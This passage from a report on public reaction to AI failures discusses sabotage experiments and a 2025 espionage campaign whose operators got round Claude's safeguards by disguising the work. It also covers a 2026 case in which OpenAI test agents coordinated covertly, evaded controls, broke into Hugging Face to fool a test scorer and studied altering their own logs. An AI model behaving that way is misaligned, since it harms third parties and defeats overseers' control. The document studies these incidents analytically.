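Later experiments have supported the basic finding but not always the explanation. In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in different settings and again found that people generalised more from an AI's errors than from comparable human errors. They attribute this to people's belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes.

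The two explanations suggest different remedies. If people assume that all algorithms are alike, an agency in Kentucky can show that its system differs from the one in Arkansas. If they assume that algorithms never learn, the agency would do better to show that engineers have found and corrected the fault. Some people may hold both beliefs, and they will want both kinds of evidence.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people used several algorithms for different tasks, such as forecasting and sorting things into categories. After one algorithm performed badly, they were less willing to use the other, unrelated ones. Participants saw the poor performance for themselves, which is closer to ordinary life than reading a news story. The 2026 paper studies a single system that does many jobs, and tests whether people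 update their beliefs as Bayes' rule recommends. A chatbot's mistake in arithmetic may be evidence about the quality of its legal advice, but it is hard to say how much.

People may misjudge what an AI's failures and successes mean by treating it as if it had human abilities. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of an economics paper that tested this in laboratory experiments. People drew overly strong conclusions when an AI failed at something humans find easy or succeeded at something humans find hard. We would be right not to trust an accountant with a tax return if she couldn't add two small numbers, but an AI system that made the same mistake might still be good at tax returns, because what is easy for a person need not be easy for a machine.

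An AI failure can seem ominous because it looks stupid, even if it does little harm. Judging AI by how intelligent it seems can also make people too confident. A system that passes a difficult medical exam may impress patients who would be alarmed to learn what simple things it gets wrong.

### When one AI does something wrong on purpose

The experiments on benefits all concerned honest mistakes. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) studied something closer to deliberate wrongdoing and included the comparison that the benefits studies lacked. Participants read about an assistant in an office with an urgent deadline. The assistant either intentionally downloaded malicious software so that the damage would give it an excuse for falling behind, or downloaded ordinary software and did its work. Some participants read that the assistant was human and others that it was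 an AI system.

Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and others of its kind, were to do various bad things, such as breaking the law after an authority figure had told them not to. About 720 people took part in the first study and 684 in the second. These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Group that participants rated | After ordinary behaviour | After sabotage | Change |
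|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first study) | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human assistants (first study) | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AIs in general (second study) | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Humans in general (second study) | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

In the first study, sabotage by one assistant damaged the reputations of both chatbots and human assistants, with no statistically significant difference between the two. In the second, one AI's sabotage made people think worse of all AIs, while one human's sabotage had almost no effect on their opinion of humanity.

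In the second study, more of the change in opinion about the individual carried over to the group when the assistant was an AI than when it was human. Sabotage raised the rating of the AI assistant by 2.79 points and the rating of AIs in general by 1.10, or about 39 percent as much. It raised the rating of the human assistant by 2.88 points and the rating of humans in general by 0.10, or about 3 percent as much.

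Even after reading about the sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to behave badly (3.61) than humans in general (4.15). The double standard was that a single example changed their view of AIs more than their view of humans. That could be reasonable. Everyone has known hundreds of people and learns little from one more bad colleague, whereas many of the participants had little experience of AI and none had read of an AI assistant quite like this one.

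The second study also differed from the first in that the assistant had a name, Ezal, and every participant rated both AIs and humans as whole groups, instead of rating only AI or only human assistants. Manoli and colleagues suspect that people see humanity as varied and AIs as similar to one another, but they didn't test this directly. It might be fairer to compare AIs in general with a human group that participants know equally little about.

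Of the experiments on AI described so far, this one comes closest to measuring signal value. The ratings are partly forecasts of what other AIs would do, and the group that read about ordinary behaviour shows what people expected without the sabotage. But the researchers measured general wickedness, so a participant might have rated AIs worse without expecting any particular kind of harm. They also excluded the people who failed checks on what they had read, about 18 percent of those recruited, so the results describe fairly attentive readers. And since the assistant meant to do harm, its behaviour was more like a misalignment incident than an AI failure. People may generalise less from an honest mistake.

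### Driverless cars before and after a fatal crash

In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The motoring organisation AAA surveyed American drivers before and after the crash about whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car.

The share of respondents afraid of self-driving cars fell from 78 percent in early 2017 to 63 percent in December, according to *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018). It rose to 73 percent in the next survey, released in May 2018, according to Hawkins's *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*.

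| Survey | Drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| Published in May 2018, after the crash | 73% |
| Published in March 2019 | More than 70% |
| 2025 | 61% |

The ten-point rise is probably not due to sampling error, which would usually produce a difference of less than six points even with only 500 people in each survey. But several crashes had been in the news by then, two of them fatal, so we can't attribute the whole rise to Uber's. Fear had also fallen by 15 points during 2017, which shows that opinion could change a lot without a famous accident. After the crashes, people were still slightly less afraid than in early 2017.

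The new level of fear lasted. Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that more than seven in ten drivers were still afraid a year after the crash. If the crashes caused the whole rise, less than a third of their effect had worn off. Reactions to terrorist attacks faded faster, halving within about three months in the travel figures that Burns collected. But those figures counted actual journeys, and people who never expect to ride in a driverless car can keep saying they would be afraid of one without giving anything up.

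By 2025 the share of drivers who were afraid of self-driving cars had fallen to about where it was before the crashes. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that 13 percent of drivers would trust a self-driving car, up from 9 percent a year earlier. KQAK's *AAA*, a local radio station's account of the same survey, adds that 61 percent were afraid and 26 percent unsure. In the seven years after the 2018 crashes, people could have heard about many other crashes and uneventful rides, so the figures can't show when the effect of the 2018 crashes ended.

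It can be reasonable to become more afraid after a single death. Suppose ordinary drivers kill one person per 100 million miles, and a company's test cars have covered 5 million miles when one of them kills somebody. If the cars are as safe as ordinary drivers, the chance of a death by then was about 5 percent. If they are ten times as dangerous, it was about 39 percent. The death therefore multiplies the odds that the cars are ten times as dangerous, rather than as safe as ordinary drivers, by about eight.

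Those odds concern one company's cars, while AAA asked about self-driving cars in general. Someone who became much more afraid of all of them was assuming that other companies' cars had similar faults, just as some of Longoni's participants assumed that Kentucky's algorithm resembled the one in Arkansas. We can't tell from AAA's question who made that assumption. The question also doesn't isolate signal value, because a person may be afraid to ride in a self-driving car for many reasons besides expecting more crashes.

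### Blame for misuse

When a fraudster clones a manager's voice and talks an employee into sending money, people can blame the fraudster, the company that made the voice software, or the technology itself. Much of the research that might explain whom they blame is about failures, where nobody intended harm, and the results conflict.

Manoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which 513 people read about a decision that put others at risk. When harm followed, participants blamed the decision-maker less if it was an AI than if it was a person or a corporation. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people look for a human to hold responsible. Similarly, studies of service robots found that people blamed the robots less than the firms that used them. But in a study by Hong, 248 people consistently blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver for the same accident. Longoni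 and colleagues cite research in which people instead thought it more acceptable for an automated car to harm a pedestrian than for an ordinary driver to do so.

None of these experiments included a malicious user, so they can't show how people would divide the blame for AI misuse. Ames and Fiske's work on intent suggests that most of it would fall on the malicious user, but their participants had no software company to blame. An experiment could test this by describing the same AI fraud to everyone and varying what the developer had done. The developer might have ignored warnings about voice cloning in one version, and installed safeguards that the fraudster got around in another.

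Blame isn't the same as signal value in any case. An employee may hold the fraudster entirely responsible and still expect a wave of similar frauds, because anyone can buy the software. A survey could keep these judgments apart by asking questions such as the following:

| Possible question | What the answer would reveal |
|---|---|
| How much responsibility does each of these have for the fraud: the person who committed it, and the company that made the software? | Blame |
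| How likely is this person to commit another fraud in the next year, by any means? | Concern about the attacker |
| How likely is someone else to commit a similar fraud with the same software? | Concern about this product |
| How likely is someone else to commit a similar fraud with another company's software? | Concern about the technology |

To measure signal value, researchers would have to ask the last three questions both before and after people learned of the fraud, or compare people who had heard about it with people who hadn't. The answers would also help a government decide what to do. If people mainly worry about one product, its maker can reassure them by changing it, but that won't help much if they expect criminals to switch to a competitor.

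### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to spy on other organisations. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers broke into a few of them. Anthropic was highly confident that the group, which it called GTG-1002, was sponsored by the Chinese state.

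Human operators chose the targets and built the system that ran the attacks. They got round Claude's safeguards by disguising the purpose of the work. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days investigating, banning accounts and alerting the organisations concerned.

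The disclosure supports two quite different messages:

- **A hostile group is at work.** A state is willing to use AI for espionage, has the means to do so, and may try again with another company's model.
- **The tool makes such work easy.** Anyone with access to a capable AI system may soon be able to do what once took a team of experienced hackers.

Anthropic named the kind of group responsible, but also wrote that the barriers to sophisticated attacks had dropped substantially and that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks on this scale. *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Underhill, 2025), published the next day on a security news site, reported both the link to China and a significant escalation in what attackers can do.

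Governments can expose the group or impose sanctions, but if many others can now do what it did, developers need better safeguards and possible victims need better defences.

The campaign is stronger evidence for the first message than for the second. A state-sponsored group presumably has skilled staff, so its success doesn't show that amateurs could manage without them. Suppose a security manager thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI now lets amateurs run such a campaign. If it does, there was an 80 percent chance of seeing a state-sponsored group run one this year, and if it doesn't, there was still a 60 percent chance, because states have good hackers anyway. After the news, the odds become

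(0.30 / 0.70) × (0.80 / 0.60) ≈ 0.57

which is a probability of only about 36 percent. Now suppose the culprits had turned out to be amateurs. If the chance of that was 40 percent when AI makes it possible and 2 percent when it doesn't, the probability would jump to about 90 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why the identity of an attacker can matter even to someone who is interested only in the tool.

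How the campaign worked is better evidence about the tool than the fact that it happened. If people made only a handful of decisions in each attack, a small team could attack many targets at once, and a less skilled group might manage an attack if given a ready-made system. Anthropic also saw human involvement declining, since people had directed the operations much more closely in cases it reported a few months earlier. But Claude sometimes invented passwords or claimed to have found secrets that were already public, and someone had to notice these errors, which an amateur might not do.

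Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and it argued in the same post that the abilities the hackers had exploited also make Claude valuable for defence. A sceptical reader might think the company had a reason to make the AI sound impressive, but it also admitted that hackers had got past its safeguards, which could harm its reputation. Anthropic could see only how people used Claude, though it thought the case probably reflected how other leading models behave too. If other developers look less hard for misuse or don't disclose it, the public may wrongly conclude from Anthropic's openness that Claude is unusually dangerous.

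Details can also become more dramatic as a story spreads, as they did in the chains of messages that Jagiello and Hills studied. Anthropic's "80–90%" became "up to 90%" in Underhill's article, which is accurate but leaves out the lower figure. Anthropic itself made a larger mistake when its post originally said that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. A day later, it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Anyone who read only the first version would have thought the attack was hundreds of times faster than it was.

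Anthropic's post doesn't measure how the public reacted, and polls about AI in general don't separate this event from everything else people had heard that year, so neither shows which of the two messages people took from the campaign. Researchers could test this by describing the campaign to everyone in an experiment, then telling some participants that the group had disbanded and others that developers had found a reliable way to block this use of their models. News that the group had disbanded should lower forecasts of future attacks more if people are worried mainly about the group, while news of the block should lower them more if people think the tool has made such attacks easy.

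## How the public reads misalignment incidents

In the espionage campaign of 2025, human hackers chose the targets and an AI system carried out most of the operation. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where people share AI models and data, though nobody had told them to attack it. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.)

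The Hugging Face breach was a misalignment incident because OpenAI's agents competently pursued something the company did not want. OpenAI meant no harm, so in one sense the breach was an accident. But the agents looked for a way in, shared what they found and kept at it for days, as attackers do. Willison's (2026) headline, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, includes both ideas.

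The July breach is odd because the attacking agents adapted to defences but did not clearly intend to do harm. Early in the month OpenAI closed the routes that agents had used to get round its controls, and within days agents had found others. Yet as far as investigators could tell, they were trying to pass a test.

OpenAI also had more power over these attackers than any government has over terrorists. It could switch them off, lock away the model and change how it trained the next one. In that respect the breach was more like a product defect, which the manufacturer can correct.

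### The breach of Hugging Face

There are two main accounts, both from 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) after two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI.

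The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into software and bring back a hidden string of data as proof. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to find out the most the models could do. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–26 May | During training, agents start leaving notes for one another and later reach the internet |
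| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff on call advise that the test can continue |
| 4–6 July | Agents overload an internal service, and OpenAI finds that they have gained administrator access and closes the routes it knows about |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumes, and agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
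| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network, connects it to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. That is nearly 60 percent of the agents on the board, but at most a few percent of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched in these tests. The higher figure is probably the better guide to how such agents behave, because most of the agents that didn't use the board may never have found it, and so never had the choice to take part.

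According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also obtained passwords and other credentials, saw a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Separately, agents gained full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. The activity did not affect OpenAI's customer data, and nobody was hurt. As with Three Mile Island, a formula based on deaths would put the harm to society at zero.

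METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete properly. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had got those answers and disqualify cheats. So they looked for a general way to fool it, and went to Hugging Face for clues. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

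Most people would have read a different account in July. On the 29th, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. The difference affects what to expect in future. An agent that is only looking for answers has no reason to continue once it has them, but these agents continued for days because they thought someone might be checking. They also studied how to alter the records of their own actions. Adding more checks may therefore give some agents more to get round, unless the developer also trains them not to try.

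The finding about motive is not certain. It comes mostly from about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. The records were so long that METR's investigators relied heavily on other AI agents to read them, and the investigators describe these other agents as often unreliable.

### Four readings

People who hear about the breach could draw at least four conclusions, and each leads to a different forecast and a different remedy.

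| Reading | What to expect next | What should be done |
|---|---|---|
| The test was badly set up | Similar escapes from similar tests | Isolate tests properly and remove impossible tasks |
| The company is incompetent or secretive | Other kinds of trouble at OpenAI | Send in outside inspectors and make reporting compulsory |
| No one can control the technology | Similar breaches at other developers, however careful | Slow or stop development until someone finds a way to control it |
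| The AI is a hostile actor | Attacks even when there is no test to pass | Confine and watch the agents, and assume they will not cooperate |

Good evidence supports the first reading. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among them. Agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier things the longer they worked. OpenAI adds that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

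But the behaviour began two months earlier in training unrelated to hacking, so a better hacking test would not have removed the cause. In May an agent needed a scientific file it couldn't reach, so it left a note asking other agents to upload it. Training had rewarded some cheating, and OpenAI found that both this kind of unauthorised communication and attempts to get at hidden files became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the breach.

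There is also a strong case that OpenAI managed the risk badly. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who led the response in July did not understand that the agents were communicating. They restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. Willison's favourite detail is that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face already had.

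The evidence of secrecy is weaker. OpenAI went public the day after it made the connection, and it gave METR more than a thousand unedited records. But it kept several subjects out of METR's investigation, including the earlier incidents in training, the later takeover of its own research cluster and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could also remove anything non-public from METR's report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report notes.

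METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its decisions about the text. A reader who already distrusts OpenAI may think METR went easy on it. METR says it stands by its conclusions, and its report contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI.

A person who accepts the second reading will want someone with more authority to investigate. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent studies of the root causes of such incidents. Investigators would ask whether particular training runs had taught the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR thinks a full study could take weeks or months.

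The third reading extends well beyond one company. OpenAI partly encourages it by warning that many other models, including ones anyone can download, will soon have comparable abilities. The agents also got round the July repairs, which supports this reading. But these controls were far from the best possible, and staff had ignored or misunderstood several alarms, so the failure is little evidence about whether strong controls would fail. If a developer had noticed the notes in May and stopped the training run, that would have been good evidence that control is possible, but it probably would never have reached the news.

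As for hostility, some agents knew they were doing something wrong. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". Another wrote that agents should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and paused until a third posted a message telling it to go ahead within six minutes. Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

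An agent that ignores other people's property to pass a test is dangerous, but it differs from one that wants to hurt them. If the agents were hostile, we would expect them to attack Hugging Face even when this didn't help them in the test, and the two accounts contain no evidence of that. The distinction may matter less to Hugging Face, because it had to clean up its servers either way.

A person can believe several of these things at once, but their remedies can conflict. If the test was badly set up, OpenAI should run better tests, and perhaps more of them. If nobody can control the technology, running powerful agents with their safeguards off is reckless, and there should be fewer tests. Stopping the tests would prevent breaches of this kind, but developers would release models knowing less about what they can do.

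### How the press described it

Hugging Face disclosed the breach first, on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was working with Hugging Face to deal with a "security incident during model evaluation". OpenAI's wording favours the first reading, since it places the problem in the test and mentions no failure by the company.

Coverage a week later was still fairly gentle about the agents. Fortune's article of 29 July said under one heading that the AI "was just completing a task", although the writer wasn't sure whether that was more or less scary. By 26 August, when the reports came out, another article in Fortune (2026) called the breach a "rogue AI incident" and said it would explain what OpenAI had left out.

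The technical report gave journalists much more evidence about OpenAI's management, and several led with it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), written for security professionals, emphasised gaps in monitoring and governance. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its developer wants) as of security.

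IANS used the report for a story about bad managers, while CyberScoop used it for a story about AI that doesn't do what its makers want. Security journalists may have preferred the story about managers because their readers know how to fix a bad response plan. Someone who read only CyberScoop would have more reason to worry about other developers than someone who read only IANS, who might conclude that a well-run company would be safe.

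These few articles come mostly from technology, business and security publications, and they don't show what television viewers heard. A fair comparison would need a large sample of coverage, with people who didn't know the study's purpose sorting each item by the interpretation it presents. It would also have to measure what readers concluded, because someone can read an article about missed alarms and remember only that hundreds of AI agents attacked a company.

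### Which ripples the breach caused

We can attribute a consequence to the breach only if it came afterwards and there is some evidence of a connection, such as a statement from the people who acted.

OpenAI's response passes this test. The company says it locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model receives rewards for successful behaviour) and sped up work on alignment. Delays like these set a company back in a race with its competitors. But OpenAI attributes the wider tightening of its safeguards to both the breach and the abilities of its next model, Astra, so some of that tightening might have happened without the breach.

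The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, was already investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026). The disclosure therefore can't have prompted the inquiry, though it may have given the investigators more to ask about.

The breach's role in September's arguments about slowing AI down is less clear. Early that month a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned because he feared AI might wipe out humanity, and leaders of several AI companies then called for a slower pace. These events came after the breach and concerned the same danger, but people at AI companies had other reasons to worry, including what they knew about their own unreleased models.

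### A pattern, a cover-up or business as usual

Within ten days of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported a fourth case in September, in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

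For anyone who had blamed OpenAI's managers, this was new and important information. Suppose a reader of the news thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the weakness behind the July breach is common to the leading developers, and a 60 percent chance that it is peculiar to OpenAI. If it is common, another developer that searches its records has a 60 percent chance of finding a similar breach, and if it isn't, the chance is 10 percent. After one other developer searches and finds a breach, the chance that the weakness is common becomes

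(0.40 × 0.60) / [(0.40 × 0.60) + (0.60 × 0.10)] = 80%

This assumes that only one other developer looked. If five looked, the answer depends on how many found something:

| Developers out of five that found a similar breach | Chance that the weakness is common |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 3 | 97% |

One disclosure from five developers' searches is reassuring, but it would look like a pattern to a reader who never heard that the other four found nothing. These numbers are invented, on the assumption that each search is independent and honest, but a developer with poor records may find nothing because it can't see what its agents did.

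The gap between April and the end of July could also mean either that the company hid the breach or that it didn't know about it, and OpenAI's case shows that companies can be late because they didn't know. The date of a breach is therefore poor evidence of dishonesty. It is more useful to know when somebody at the company first understood what had happened and how long they then waited to tell the victim.

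A company that takes three months to discover a problem with its agents, then reports it truthfully at once, may be honest and still unable to protect anyone. People who worry mainly about honesty should be relieved that the company hid nothing, but those who worry mainly about control should find the delay almost as ominous as a cover-up.

A third possibility is that repeated disclosures make such breaches seem routine. People can get used to near misses when each one ends without obvious damage, and most of these breaches had no effect that most people would notice. Nobody seems to have asked people how they understood the later disclosures, so we can't say which of these effects was the most common. Researchers could find out by telling some survey participants about one breach and others about four, then asking both groups how likely they think a more serious one is.

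### What the polls show

Measuring whether the breach changed public opinion requires a question that the same pollster asked in the same words shortly before July and again afterwards. Of the polls discussed here, the closest match is a pair from Quinnipiac University, which asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) describes the answers as little changed since March. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* gives the earlier figures.

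The other repeated questions are less suitable. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, but it compares the result with August, when the breach was already public. The remaining comparisons, from Semafor, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, go back a year or more.

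| Poll | What it measured | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI is having a negative effect on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |
| Bentley–Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | Nearly 40% (2026) |
| Rutgers | Angry about AI | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (August 2026) |
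| YouGov, liberals | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) |
| YouGov, conservatives | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) |

The Quinnipiac result gives no sign that the breach made people more pessimistic. If the September poll was about as large as the March poll, which had 1,397 participants, the usual formula puts the true change between a fall of about six points and a rise of about two. Pollsters weight their samples, which makes the real range a little wider. A shift as large as the one before the breach is therefore unlikely. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting more harm than good rose from 44 to 55 percent.

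The three-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll could be chance, if the August sample was about as large as September's. The September figure was the highest since the pollsters first asked the question in March, but even a real rise since August would fit the resignation at Anthropic and the calls for a slowdown better than a breach in July. In the same poll, 69 percent said they had followed the news about those calls.

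The longer comparisons confirm that Americans have become more negative about AI, but they can't distinguish any change in July from changes over the previous two or three years. Semafor published the Bentley–Gallup figures in late July, so most of the interviews probably took place before people could have heard of OpenAI's part in the breach.

Other polls from the autumn asked about the danger more directly but came without an earlier figure for comparison. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 percent chose "too fast" and 8 percent "too slow". YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a rise in its title and reports that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of Independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks very serious.

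Comparing results from different pollsters is not a reliable way to fill the gap. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, conducted from 13 to 15 September, in which 48 percent wanted to pause AI development. In a Quinnipiac poll published about two weeks later, 30 percent favoured stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The figure was probably lower because Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down, which drew 47 percent, and not because support for a halt had collapsed in two weeks.

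The flat Quinnipiac result has several possible explanations:

- Many people may not have heard about the breach, or may have forgotten it by September.
- Those who had heard may have expected something like it, so it didn't change their forecasts.
- The question may have been too broad. A person could become much more afraid of AI agents breaking out of tests and still expect the same mixture of good and harm from AI in daily life.
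- Good news about AI may have cancelled out the bad.

The second explanation is the most interesting, because it would mean the public was already worried and did not need the evidence. But it is hard to distinguish from the first without asking people what they had heard.

The September polls give a hint about the four readings. Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous agents harming it, and 52 percent chose humans, against 33 percent for agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and that even more worried about people using it for harm. Two months after a breach that no human had directed, most of the public still thought of a hostile actor as a person. But neither poll asked about the breach, and we don't know how people would have answered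 in June, before it happened.

Political loyalty may also be replacing judgments about particular events. YouGov found that liberals became much more worried over three years while conservatives did not, although the same incidents were in the news. About three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans said in an AP-NORC poll that AI was developing too fast. If worry about AI becomes part of belonging to one side, the next breach may move opinion even less.

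A better test would be possible if the Annenberg Public Policy Center repeated the survey questions reported in its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). About 1,300 Americans answered them in February and March, and another 1,300 or so answered them between 16 June and 19 July, ending two days before OpenAI's disclosure. A third survey could measure how answers had changed since that recent baseline and compare the change with that between the first two surveys.

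### The "warning shot" argument

Some people who worry about AI have long expected that a visible but limited accident would do what their arguments could not. They call such an event a warning shot. OpenAI used the phrase for the July breach, and one of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. The reasoning has roughly four steps:

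1. Voters and officials ignore abstract warnings because nothing like the predicted disaster has happened.
2. A real incident gives them evidence they can't easily dismiss.
3. The public becomes more worried and demands protection.
4. Governments respond with rules that make a disaster less likely.

Three Mile Island is the usual precedent because it killed nobody and led to new safety rules. The breach is similar in some ways. The technology is unfamiliar, the operators did not understand what was happening, and an official-sounding reassurance would have been wrong on almost any day between late May and mid-July.

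Critics can dispute each step. If people were already worried, an incident adds less to their worry. If it has four plausible interpretations, people who dislike regulation can choose the one in which the test was badly designed. The public may be alarmed and still care more about jobs or competition with China. And a hurried government may pass rules aimed at the last incident, such as strict standards for hacking tests, while agents learn bad behavior in ordinary training.

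There is also reason to be careful when a company calls its own failure a warning shot, because the phrase shifts attention from who ignored the alarm on 27 June to what AI in general may do next. OpenAI described the breach as a warning "for us and for the world", which is fair if other developers have similar problems. But few people would accept a railway describing a wreck caused by its own bad maintenance as a warning about trains.

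The record favours the critics on the first step, since Americans had become far more negative about AI in the year before the breach, without an event of this kind. Quinnipiac's figures also count against the simple form of the third step, because pessimism did not clearly rise afterwards. A narrower version could still be true if people now worry more about agents escaping control and no pollster has measured it.

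By September, 86 percent of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 74 percent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Without earlier figures, we can't attribute any of this support for regulation to the breach, since people may have felt much the same in the spring.

The fourth step had made little progress in Washington when the Reuters/Ipsos poll ended on 20 September. Politicians as different as Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon had called for federal action, but President Trump favoured rapid development and the House of Representatives was away until November. Two months is too soon to conclude that no law will follow. The rules prompted by Three Mile Island took longer, and the presidential commission did not report until seven months after the accident.

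The breach clearly had an effect inside OpenAI, which delayed expensive training within weeks. This suggests a different route from the one in the argument. People who work with AI agents every day may learn more from such an incident than the public does, because they know which safeguards should have stopped it and whether their own are any better. If they then speak out or resign, the public may react to them rather than to the breach. The increase in the Reuters/Ipsos poll came at about the right time to fit this explanation, but it is too small to show whether the explanation is correct.
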